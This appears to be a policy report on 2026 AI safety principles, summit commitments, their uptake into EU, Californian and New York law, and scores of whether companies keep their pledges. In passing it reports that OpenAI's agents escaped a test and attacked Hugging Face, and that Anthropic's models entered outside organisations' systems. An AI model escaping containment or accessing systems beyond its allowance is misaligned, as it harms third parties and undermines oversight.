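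The principles cover areas including prudence at the frontier, human accountability, the environment, and fair sharing of AI's benefits. Under them, AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". They contain no tests or thresholds, and IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) quotes the foundation as saying they don't aim to prescribe a regulatory system. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told IT-Online that engineers still had to put them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

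According to one more specific passage, absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement. This is a significant thing for companies to accept, even in a text without obligations, because the Seoul commitments left them to decide where such limits lie. Stuart Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, drew a similar conclusion when he welcomed the principles, telling the BBC that companies can't go on deciding alone what happens.

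Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate such an agreement, which leaders would ratify in Manchester in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The G20 took up the OECD AI Principles within weeks of their adoption in 2019, but those had no limits or deadlines.

Governments also signed several narrower texts in November 2026. In the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. The United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which The National describes as a commitment to protect AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains. The declaration therefore mainly concerns the industry's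 security and has little to do with how developers test their models.

### Which developers and states are missing

Only two of the major developers below, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Seoul, White House and Paris texts.

| Developer | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
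| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes, joined later | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu.ai | Yes | No | No |

A company may be missing from a list of signatories without having refused to sign. The White House negotiated with a small group of American companies, so Mistral, which is French, had no obvious reason to take part. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris declaration is harder to explain this way, since it was open to them and remained open afterwards. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, signed none of the three.

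The United States joined the Seoul Declaration under President Biden but neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration under President Trump. China signed none of these three, although it had joined the more general Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Germany and the European Commission supported the Call but are not on the Paris list, and 15 of the Call's 20 countries are missing from it. Membership changes from one text to the next, so there is no stable group of states that could revise a common document over time, as the IADC's members do.

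### Where the texts stand on the path to national rules

Most of these texts are near the start of the usual path from drafting to endorsement, national uptake and assessment, even though leaders have already approved them.

| Text | Main drafters | Who approved it | Place on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | G7 officials | G7 leaders | Endorsed in general terms, with self-reports by companies since 2025 |
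| Seoul commitments | Summit hosts and companies | 20 companies; leaders of ten countries and the EU noted them | Each company drafts its own technical content |
| Call for Control | Finland and Norway | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Before drafting, as it asks others to write standards |
| White House Joint Commitment | US government and companies | Six companies and the US president | Voluntary national arrangement, without international endorsement |
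| Paris Declaration | France and participants | Nine countries and nine companies | Before drafting, with a common framework planned |
| Dumfries House Principles | Participants in Ditchley's talks | Companies that took part | Before drafting, as a statement of values |

The Seoul commitments fit the path taken by the space debris guidelines least well. Space operators applied a single text that experts had already written, but AI developers made their promise first and then each wrote its own safety framework. An international body that wanted to endorse the result would have to choose among about twenty frameworks or write a new one.

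Summits are quick, partly because governments that disagree can stay away. Nobody had to persuade the United States or China before the Paris signing. COPUOS is slower, but the United States, Russia and China have all agreed to its debris guidelines.

### What the United Nations has endorsed

In March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development (resolution 78/265). That July, it adopted a Chinese proposal on helping countries build expertise in AI (resolution 78/311). In September 2024, its members agreed on the Global Digital Compact, which included plans for an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The Assembly set the terms for both in resolution 79/325 in August 2025.

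These four resolutions support general aims and create forums for discussing AI, but none endorses the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments or any other set of technical guidelines for frontier developers. The scientific panel's 40 experts report on evidence without prescribing policy, so the panel doesn't write guidelines as the IADC does. UNESCO's members adopted a detailed recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, but it addresses governments, covers subjects from education to culture, and sets no thresholds for dangerous models.

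Two events at the UN in September 2026 fell short of an endorsement by its members. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reported that Finland and Norway launched their Call on the sidelines of the General Assembly's annual meeting, and that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it the same day. But the Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and can't endorse a text on behalf of its members. The Security Council also met on AI on 23 September, a meeting the Paris Declaration lists among earlier efforts, but holding a meeting doesn't amount to approving a guideline.

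An Assembly resolution on the Call would put the proposal for a new institution to all 193 members, including the United States and China. The Assembly's current session runs until September 2027, so supporters still have time to propose a resolution.

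## How have AI safety commitments entered national law?

By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had each adopted rules that turn the companies' promise in the Seoul commitments to publish a safety framework into some kind of legal duty. Legislators did this without waiting for an international body to endorse the commitments. The rules differ in who sees the framework, how quickly companies must report incidents and whether a company must ever stop work on a dangerous model.

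### From a promise to publish to a duty to publish

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, protect them from theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The act gives few technical details, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 supplies many of the missing ones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the code with American and Chinese rules. Under the code, a company writes a "Safety and Security Framework" before it puts a model on the market, sorting risks into tiers according to what a model can measurably do. At least one tier must describe capabilities that current models haven't reached. The company also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, so that the authorities can prepare.

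The Seoul promise changed when it was written into the code. A company that follows the code gives its full framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. It publishes only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks. The public may therefore see less than the companies promised at Seoul.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, stays closer to the original promise. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities and what precautions they take when a model passes a threshold. The law covers cyberattacks, models that evade their developer's control, and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally.

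New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has nearly the same text as California's law, according to Zhang and colleagues, but is stricter on some points, such as fines for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement for audits from 2028. California only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, much as the Seoul commitments did.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
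|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, defined much as in California |
| What they publish or report | Full framework to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed; reports of the most serious incidents within two to five days | Framework and a report on each new model, both public; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Public framework; safety incidents within 72 hours |
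| Who enforces it | European Commission, through the AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Main duties apply from | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The maximum European fine for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. In California, the same company would pay at most $1 million for one violation, less than many developers spend on testing a single model. A California fine could still hurt the company by showing customers and investors that it broke its own rules.

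### The promise to stop

The code of practice also keeps a version of the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that no safeguard can make safe enough. Companies that sign the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria, but the AI Office can question both the criteria and the judgement.

California's law contains no such rule, and neither does New York's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the deployment of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban before the law took its final form.

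State law can still enforce a promise to stop if a developer puts one in its own framework, which gives developers a reason to leave it out. Under SB 53, a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic removed from its framework the commitment to pause development, citing the difficulty of acting alone. California had made frameworks binding only a month earlier but had not specified what they must contain.

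A cautious developer can therefore have more legal exposure than a careless one, because it has promised more. But published frameworks also let legislators compare what companies think is feasible.

### A voluntary code with a binding law behind it

The European code falls between a voluntary guideline and a regulation. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but all those covered by the AI Act must obey the act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. In practice, they have to persuade the regulator that their own methods are as good as the code's measures.

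Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories also expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but they then take on extra legal work and uncertainty. The US administration therefore overstated the pressure when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

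The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight of them are among the 20 companies that made the Seoul commitments. A ninth Seoul company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the act's duties on transparency and copyright. None of the Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments is on the list.

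The total of 21 signatories is weak evidence about frontier safety, because the safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Several signatories are small companies that probably have no such model, so for them signing mostly concerns transparency and copyright.

The code is also meant to be temporary, for companies to use until formal European standards for these models are ready. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the act. This presumption is a stronger legal position than the code offers, and it resembles the status that trade law gives to food standards.

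### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

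That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a conference in Dublin in October that the AI Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links these requests to the two incidents and adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

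Virkkunen later gave a slightly different account. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she described the earlier requests as general ones to the largest companies. On 6 November, the Commission sent specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe.

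The companies had filed incident reports, as the act requires, but Virkkunen said these did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have missed, so the Commission has the same problem that the IAEA has with lost radioactive sources.

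It is unclear whether the act covers these incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the act applies only to models already on the market, which would exclude a model that misbehaves during testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply to testing itself but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

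The EU AI Act can be read either as covering unreleased models or as exempting them. It ties its duties for general-purpose models to placing them on the market and exempts research and testing before that point. But it would be odd if a company could avoid all responsibility for a model inside someone else's servers by calling it unreleased. A court may have to decide. California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers catastrophic risks from internal use.

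When Virkkunen spoke to ECO in November, the AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. She said formal investigations were possible.

### Attempts to override the American state laws

The US government has tried to limit state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws and prepare a national policy. Zhang and colleagues note that such an order generally cannot override state legislation without an act of Congress. SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

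Consumer protection law offers another route. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, proposed a policy statement on AI companies that secretly steer their systems away from accurate answers. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC reasons that companies imply their systems give the most accurate output they can, and consumers rely on this, so hidden changes to the output may deceive them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* adds that even changes made to comply with a state law could count as deception. Federal law would then conflict with that state law and could displace it.

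TechFreedom, a technology policy group, had already objected to this theory in March in its *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, does not itself override any state law. Courts have long let similar state laws stand unless a company cannot obey both state and federal law.

Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would apply poorly to the frontier safety laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but don't regulate what models answer. The theory threatens laws against discriminatory outputs, for example, more than it threatens a duty to publish a safety framework.

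The federal government has also declined to build its own licensing system. An executive order of 2 June 2026 says that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out. The order therefore gives no federal agency the kind of authority that the FCC used to enforce debris limits.

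### How consumer protection law can reach a promise

A company can also create a legal risk for itself by making a public promise, even if no law requires it to make one. Under Section 5, a practice is deceptive if it includes a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. "Material" roughly means that it could affect what the consumer buys or does.

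The FTC has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* applied the same reasoning to the safety pledges that AI companies made at the White House in 2023. If a company advertises that it tests its models in a certain way and doesn't, the FTC could treat the claim like a broken privacy promise.

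*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) makes a similar argument about the White House Joint Commitment of September 2026. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). But Londono argues that because the companies committed themselves in public, the FTC may be able to use consumer law to punish a developer that breaks its commitment. Londono works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and regards the agreement as a step towards self-regulation.

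In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubt that a judge would let the FTC enforce a voluntary agreement to which it is not a party, especially when no statute gives it authority over the agreement's content. This objection would be decisive if the FTC sued for breach of the agreement, but a deception case needs no contract because it would be based on what the company led consumers to believe.

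The wording of the Joint Commitment is a bigger obstacle. It says "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits, and the companies use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former member of the US government team that negotiates security agreements with foreign investors points out that a statement worded with "believe" and "should" cannot be shown to be false, and that government lawyers would strike those words from a binding agreement.

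The firmest promise in the text is therefore about meetings, which few consumers would consider when choosing a chatbot. The agency could more easily build a case on what a company says afterwards. If a developer announced that it had set up its internal controls by the White House deadline when it had not, that would be a false statement about a present fact. The agency would still have to show that the statement mattered to consumers.

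Remedies are limited too. A first violation of Section 5 usually leads to an order to stop, and the company pays civil penalties only if it breaks the order. The FTC has also become less independent. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) describes *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president remove commissioners at will. The president who negotiated the Joint Commitment can therefore dismiss the officials who would decide whether to sue over it. In March 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that claims of deceptive advertising belong in ordinary courts, not the FTC's own proceedings.

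SB 53 avoids some of these difficulties. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. California's attorney general does not need to show that a consumer cared about the statement.

### The cases so far

The FTC disclosed an investigation of the AI industry on 30 September, the day after the companies signed the Joint Commitment. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October. It requested documents on safety incidents, protective measures, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company.

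The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is at least considering whether the companies misled customers. It doesn't show that the agency is relying on the Joint Commitment, since the incidents happened before the companies signed it.

The White House has also formed a task force on "super intelligence", whose leaders include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the group is considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies. Infobae reports that the task force ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. The order resembles the reporting duties in the state laws, but it is not backed by a statute comparable to SB 53.

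States have consumer protection laws of their own. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people in serious danger. These cases concern a product that millions of people use at home. A pledge about biological weapons or the security of model weights has less bearing on an ordinary consumer's decisions, so a victory for the states would only partly help a case about such a pledge.

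### Other national routes

South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. The act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

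Japan's AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate harmful uses and give companies guidance. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the law contains no penalties. Britain, the other host at Seoul, said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. By September 2026 it had not introduced a bill, and its AI Security Institute still tested models through voluntary arrangements with developers.

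Since August 2023, China has legally required providers of public AI services that can influence opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly concern content, including whether a model upholds "core socialist values", rather than catastrophic risk. An official framework from 2025 does discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it is not binding. Neither are the safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024.

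Chinese law therefore requires a review before release, which American law does not, but it has no equivalent of California's duty to plan for catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require safety frameworks like those in Western laws. They think these frameworks would fit China's emergency management system, which already separates prevention from monitoring and response.

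### Did the Seoul commitments cause these laws?

The table counts calendar months from May 2024, when companies made the Seoul commitments.

| Law or code | Months until adoption | Months until the main duties applied |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 7 | 20 |
| EU code of practice | 14 | 15, with enforcement after 27 |
| California SB 53 | 16 | 20 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 | 32 |

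Audits under Illinois's SB 315 will start at least 44 months after the Seoul summit. Even so, radiation protection recommendations took much longer to enter European law.

However, the dates are poor evidence that the Seoul commitments led to these laws. EU governments agreed on the AI Act's main content in December 2023 and gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies made their promises in Seoul. The binding duties behind the code of practice therefore cannot have come from those promises. California's legislators had also introduced an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol, but the governor vetoed it that September.

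The Seoul commitments and the later laws more likely have a common origin in companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit, after working on it with the research group METR. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument by Holden Karnofsky, an AI policy researcher, that companies' voluntary adoption of such frameworks could provide a prototype for regulation, and conclude that the published frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. The Seoul commitments drew on the same idea and persuaded more companies to accept it, which may have made the later laws easier to pass.

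It probably also helped that complying with California's SB 53 added little expense for developers that already had a framework, while their competitors had to produce one too. Anthropic publicly supported the bill. SpaceX had similar reasons to support the five-year limit on leaving dead satellites in orbit.

The laws also passed quickly because legislators left the hardest questions open. California let each developer set its own maximum acceptable risk, so legislators did not have to negotiate one. Any government that wants a common threshold still has to negotiate it.

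## Do AI companies keep their commitments, and who can tell?

Laws in California and the EU now push developers to write safety frameworks, but a framework reduces risk only if the company follows it. Researchers work mainly from what companies publish, which covers their promises in more detail than their conduct, so outsiders have little direct evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks.

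### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find weaknesses, known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies
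3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images
6. report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. support the use of AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

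The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies did any of this. Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 of them. The researchers turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping close to the original wording. They looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024 and ignored press reports and leaks.

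Some questions were much harder to answer than others. The companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", for example, without defining what that meant. The researchers gave a point if a company named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection got it. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers (76 per cent). Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of their disagreements, which the whole team then settled.

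The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 per cent), although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but only 17 fits the individual scores. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero, and none got full marks. The second-lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding reports of flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

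### Why a low score may only mean silence

Companies promised to publish information in only the sixth of the eight commitments. A company that guarded its weights well could still score zero if it had not disclosed how. It might have good reason not to, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. The 17 per cent figure therefore measures how much companies disclosed about their security, and their actual security may be better or worse.

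Companies have less excuse for staying silent about rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports. Wang and colleagues point out that for each question about model weights, at least one company had given an answer, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

High scores can also mislead. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 per cent, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no audio or image models. The other eight averaged 84 per cent. Similarly, some satellites meet the 25-year limit because they were already in a low orbit.

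The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that joined in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, this is the selection effect that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described in treaties. The scores can't show what any company would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges report after, say, six months on what they have done and what they changed.

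### How many Seoul signatories have published a framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an online index of the documents, lists six companies as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, are borderline cases. IBM summarised its existing AI governance without specifically addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices.

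The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that two of these eight companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had no published framework 16 months after the deadline. It did not assess the other six, so between two and eight signatories had no published framework in June.

Mistral has signed the EU code of practice, so it may have given the AI Office a framework that the public can't see. That could satisfy the European rules but would not keep the promise made at Seoul. Chinese companies can also do safety work without publishing it. DeepSeek, which did not sign the Seoul commitments, has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but has not released the results. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the social enterprise Concordia AI that found only three of 13 Chinese developers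 had published results of risk evaluations.

Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety framework, but publication doesn't show that the framework is good or that the company follows it. Judging whether the framework would keep risks low takes expertise and an agreed standard. To find out whether the company followed it when a model reached a threshold, an outsider would need the test results, the records of the decision and some assurance that both were complete.

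### Are the published frameworks adequate?

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They work for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and based their standard on practices in aviation, nuclear power and finance.

Under this standard, a company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable warning sign and a matching requirement for its safeguards. In an invented example, a company accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. Its warning sign is that beginners complete most steps of a difficult laboratory task with the model's help, and the matching requirement is that safeguards block 99.9 per cent of requests for such help. If the model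 showed the warning sign and the safeguards blocked only 95 per cent, the company would pause until they improved. It would also have to explain why 99.9 per cent was enough to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000.

No framework came close to this. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Most scored near zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. On loss of control over AI systems, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

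The researchers also worked out what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and who decides | 20% | 75% |
| Whole framework | 18% | 51% |

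The last column is perhaps the most useful, because it doesn't depend on whether AI companies should resemble airlines. The gap is largest for governance, where companies could borrow directly from other industries. But seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described anything like an executive in charge of risk. The best score for analysing risks is also low, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

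Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, that a company's practice may be better or worse than its document, and that some of the scoring is subjective. They also took their standard from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, so companies could reasonably object that SaferAI is grading them against its own scheme. But the researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can challenge any of them.

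Their main conclusion is that the frameworks currently work better for internal planning than for holding companies to account. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualify the most important steps, including a pause in development. When a company has promised only to consider something, outsiders can rarely show that it broke its promise.

### Grading what companies do

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies more broadly. Its index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to treatment of whistleblowers. Staff collect public documents and send each company a questionnaire, which five of the nine answered in 2026. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know, and the institute averages their grades. The table combines some of the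 results.

| Developer | Framework promised at Seoul | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, mostly in operation | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Published, partly in operation | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Published, partly in operation | C | C |
| Meta | Published, mostly in operation | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not published | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- |
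| xAI | Published, partly in operation | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Not published | F | F |

The entries on whether a framework is in operation come closest to addressing whether companies follow their own rules, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic's entry, for example, is based on the company's own answer to the questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

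Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the C+ threshold, and one passage of the report still lists it as a C+. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area, so a different panel might easily have moved a company up or down a step.

Some indicators also measure agreement with campaigners more than safe conduct. One records whether a company has endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's questionnaire. A company could be careful and still do badly on both. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safe individual models are in use.

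The institute and SaferAI both rate Anthropic's framework the best, but their ratings aren't independent, either. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for this area and drew on its evidence, although its own panel decided the grades.

The evidence for the index ends in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest overall scores, so a high score evidently did not rule out a serious incident, though the grades may still be fair as comparisons.

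### The OECD questionnaire

The reporting system for the Hiroshima code relies entirely on what companies choose to disclose. Since February 2025, they have been able to answer a long OECD questionnaire covering seven areas of safety and governance, including how they assess risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The OECD publishes the answers in full, so readers can compare companies question by question. It published its own comparison in September 2025.

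Of the nine developers in the index, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had submitted substantive reports by June 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although all three are based in G7 countries. The three Chinese developers had not reported either, but China is not a G7 member.

Companies' published answers have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the reports that governments send to the IAEA on radioactive sources. When a company publicly describes its incident procedure, journalists, employees and regulators can compare its later behaviour with that description. But the description can't show whether staff used the procedure the last time something went wrong.

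### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a rare case of a commitment that can be followed over several years. It ties stronger protections to higher levels of model capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the next capability threshold for dangerous weapons. It therefore applied the stricter protections as a precaution, making the model's weights more secure and its safeguards harder to bypass. By the company's own account, the policy worked as written when the required step was expensive but manageable.

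Keeping the pledge to pause would have required a far greater sacrifice. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop developing more capable models if its safety measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems. The argument is that a developer that stops alone bears the whole burden, while its rivals carry on and the danger remains. It may also lose its influence over how the technology develops.

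This is a serious argument, and one that Downs and colleagues would have predicted. In their model, a demanding commitment lasts only if breaking it leaves a party worse off than keeping it, and nobody outside Anthropic could penalise the company for changing its mind. But competition was already foreseeable when Anthropic first published the policy in 2023, and a pledge to pause that holds only until rivals catch up was never much of a safeguard.

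The Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. One of them thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The policy director of METR, which had helped Anthropic develop the original policy, feared a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because there is no longer a clear line at which a company has to stop.

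Other companies have made similar changes. According to the reviewers, OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively cancelled its earlier commitments to pause, and Meta has weakened its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a durable replacement. Laws in California and the EU are at least a partial replacement, although only the European code keeps a version of the promise to stop.

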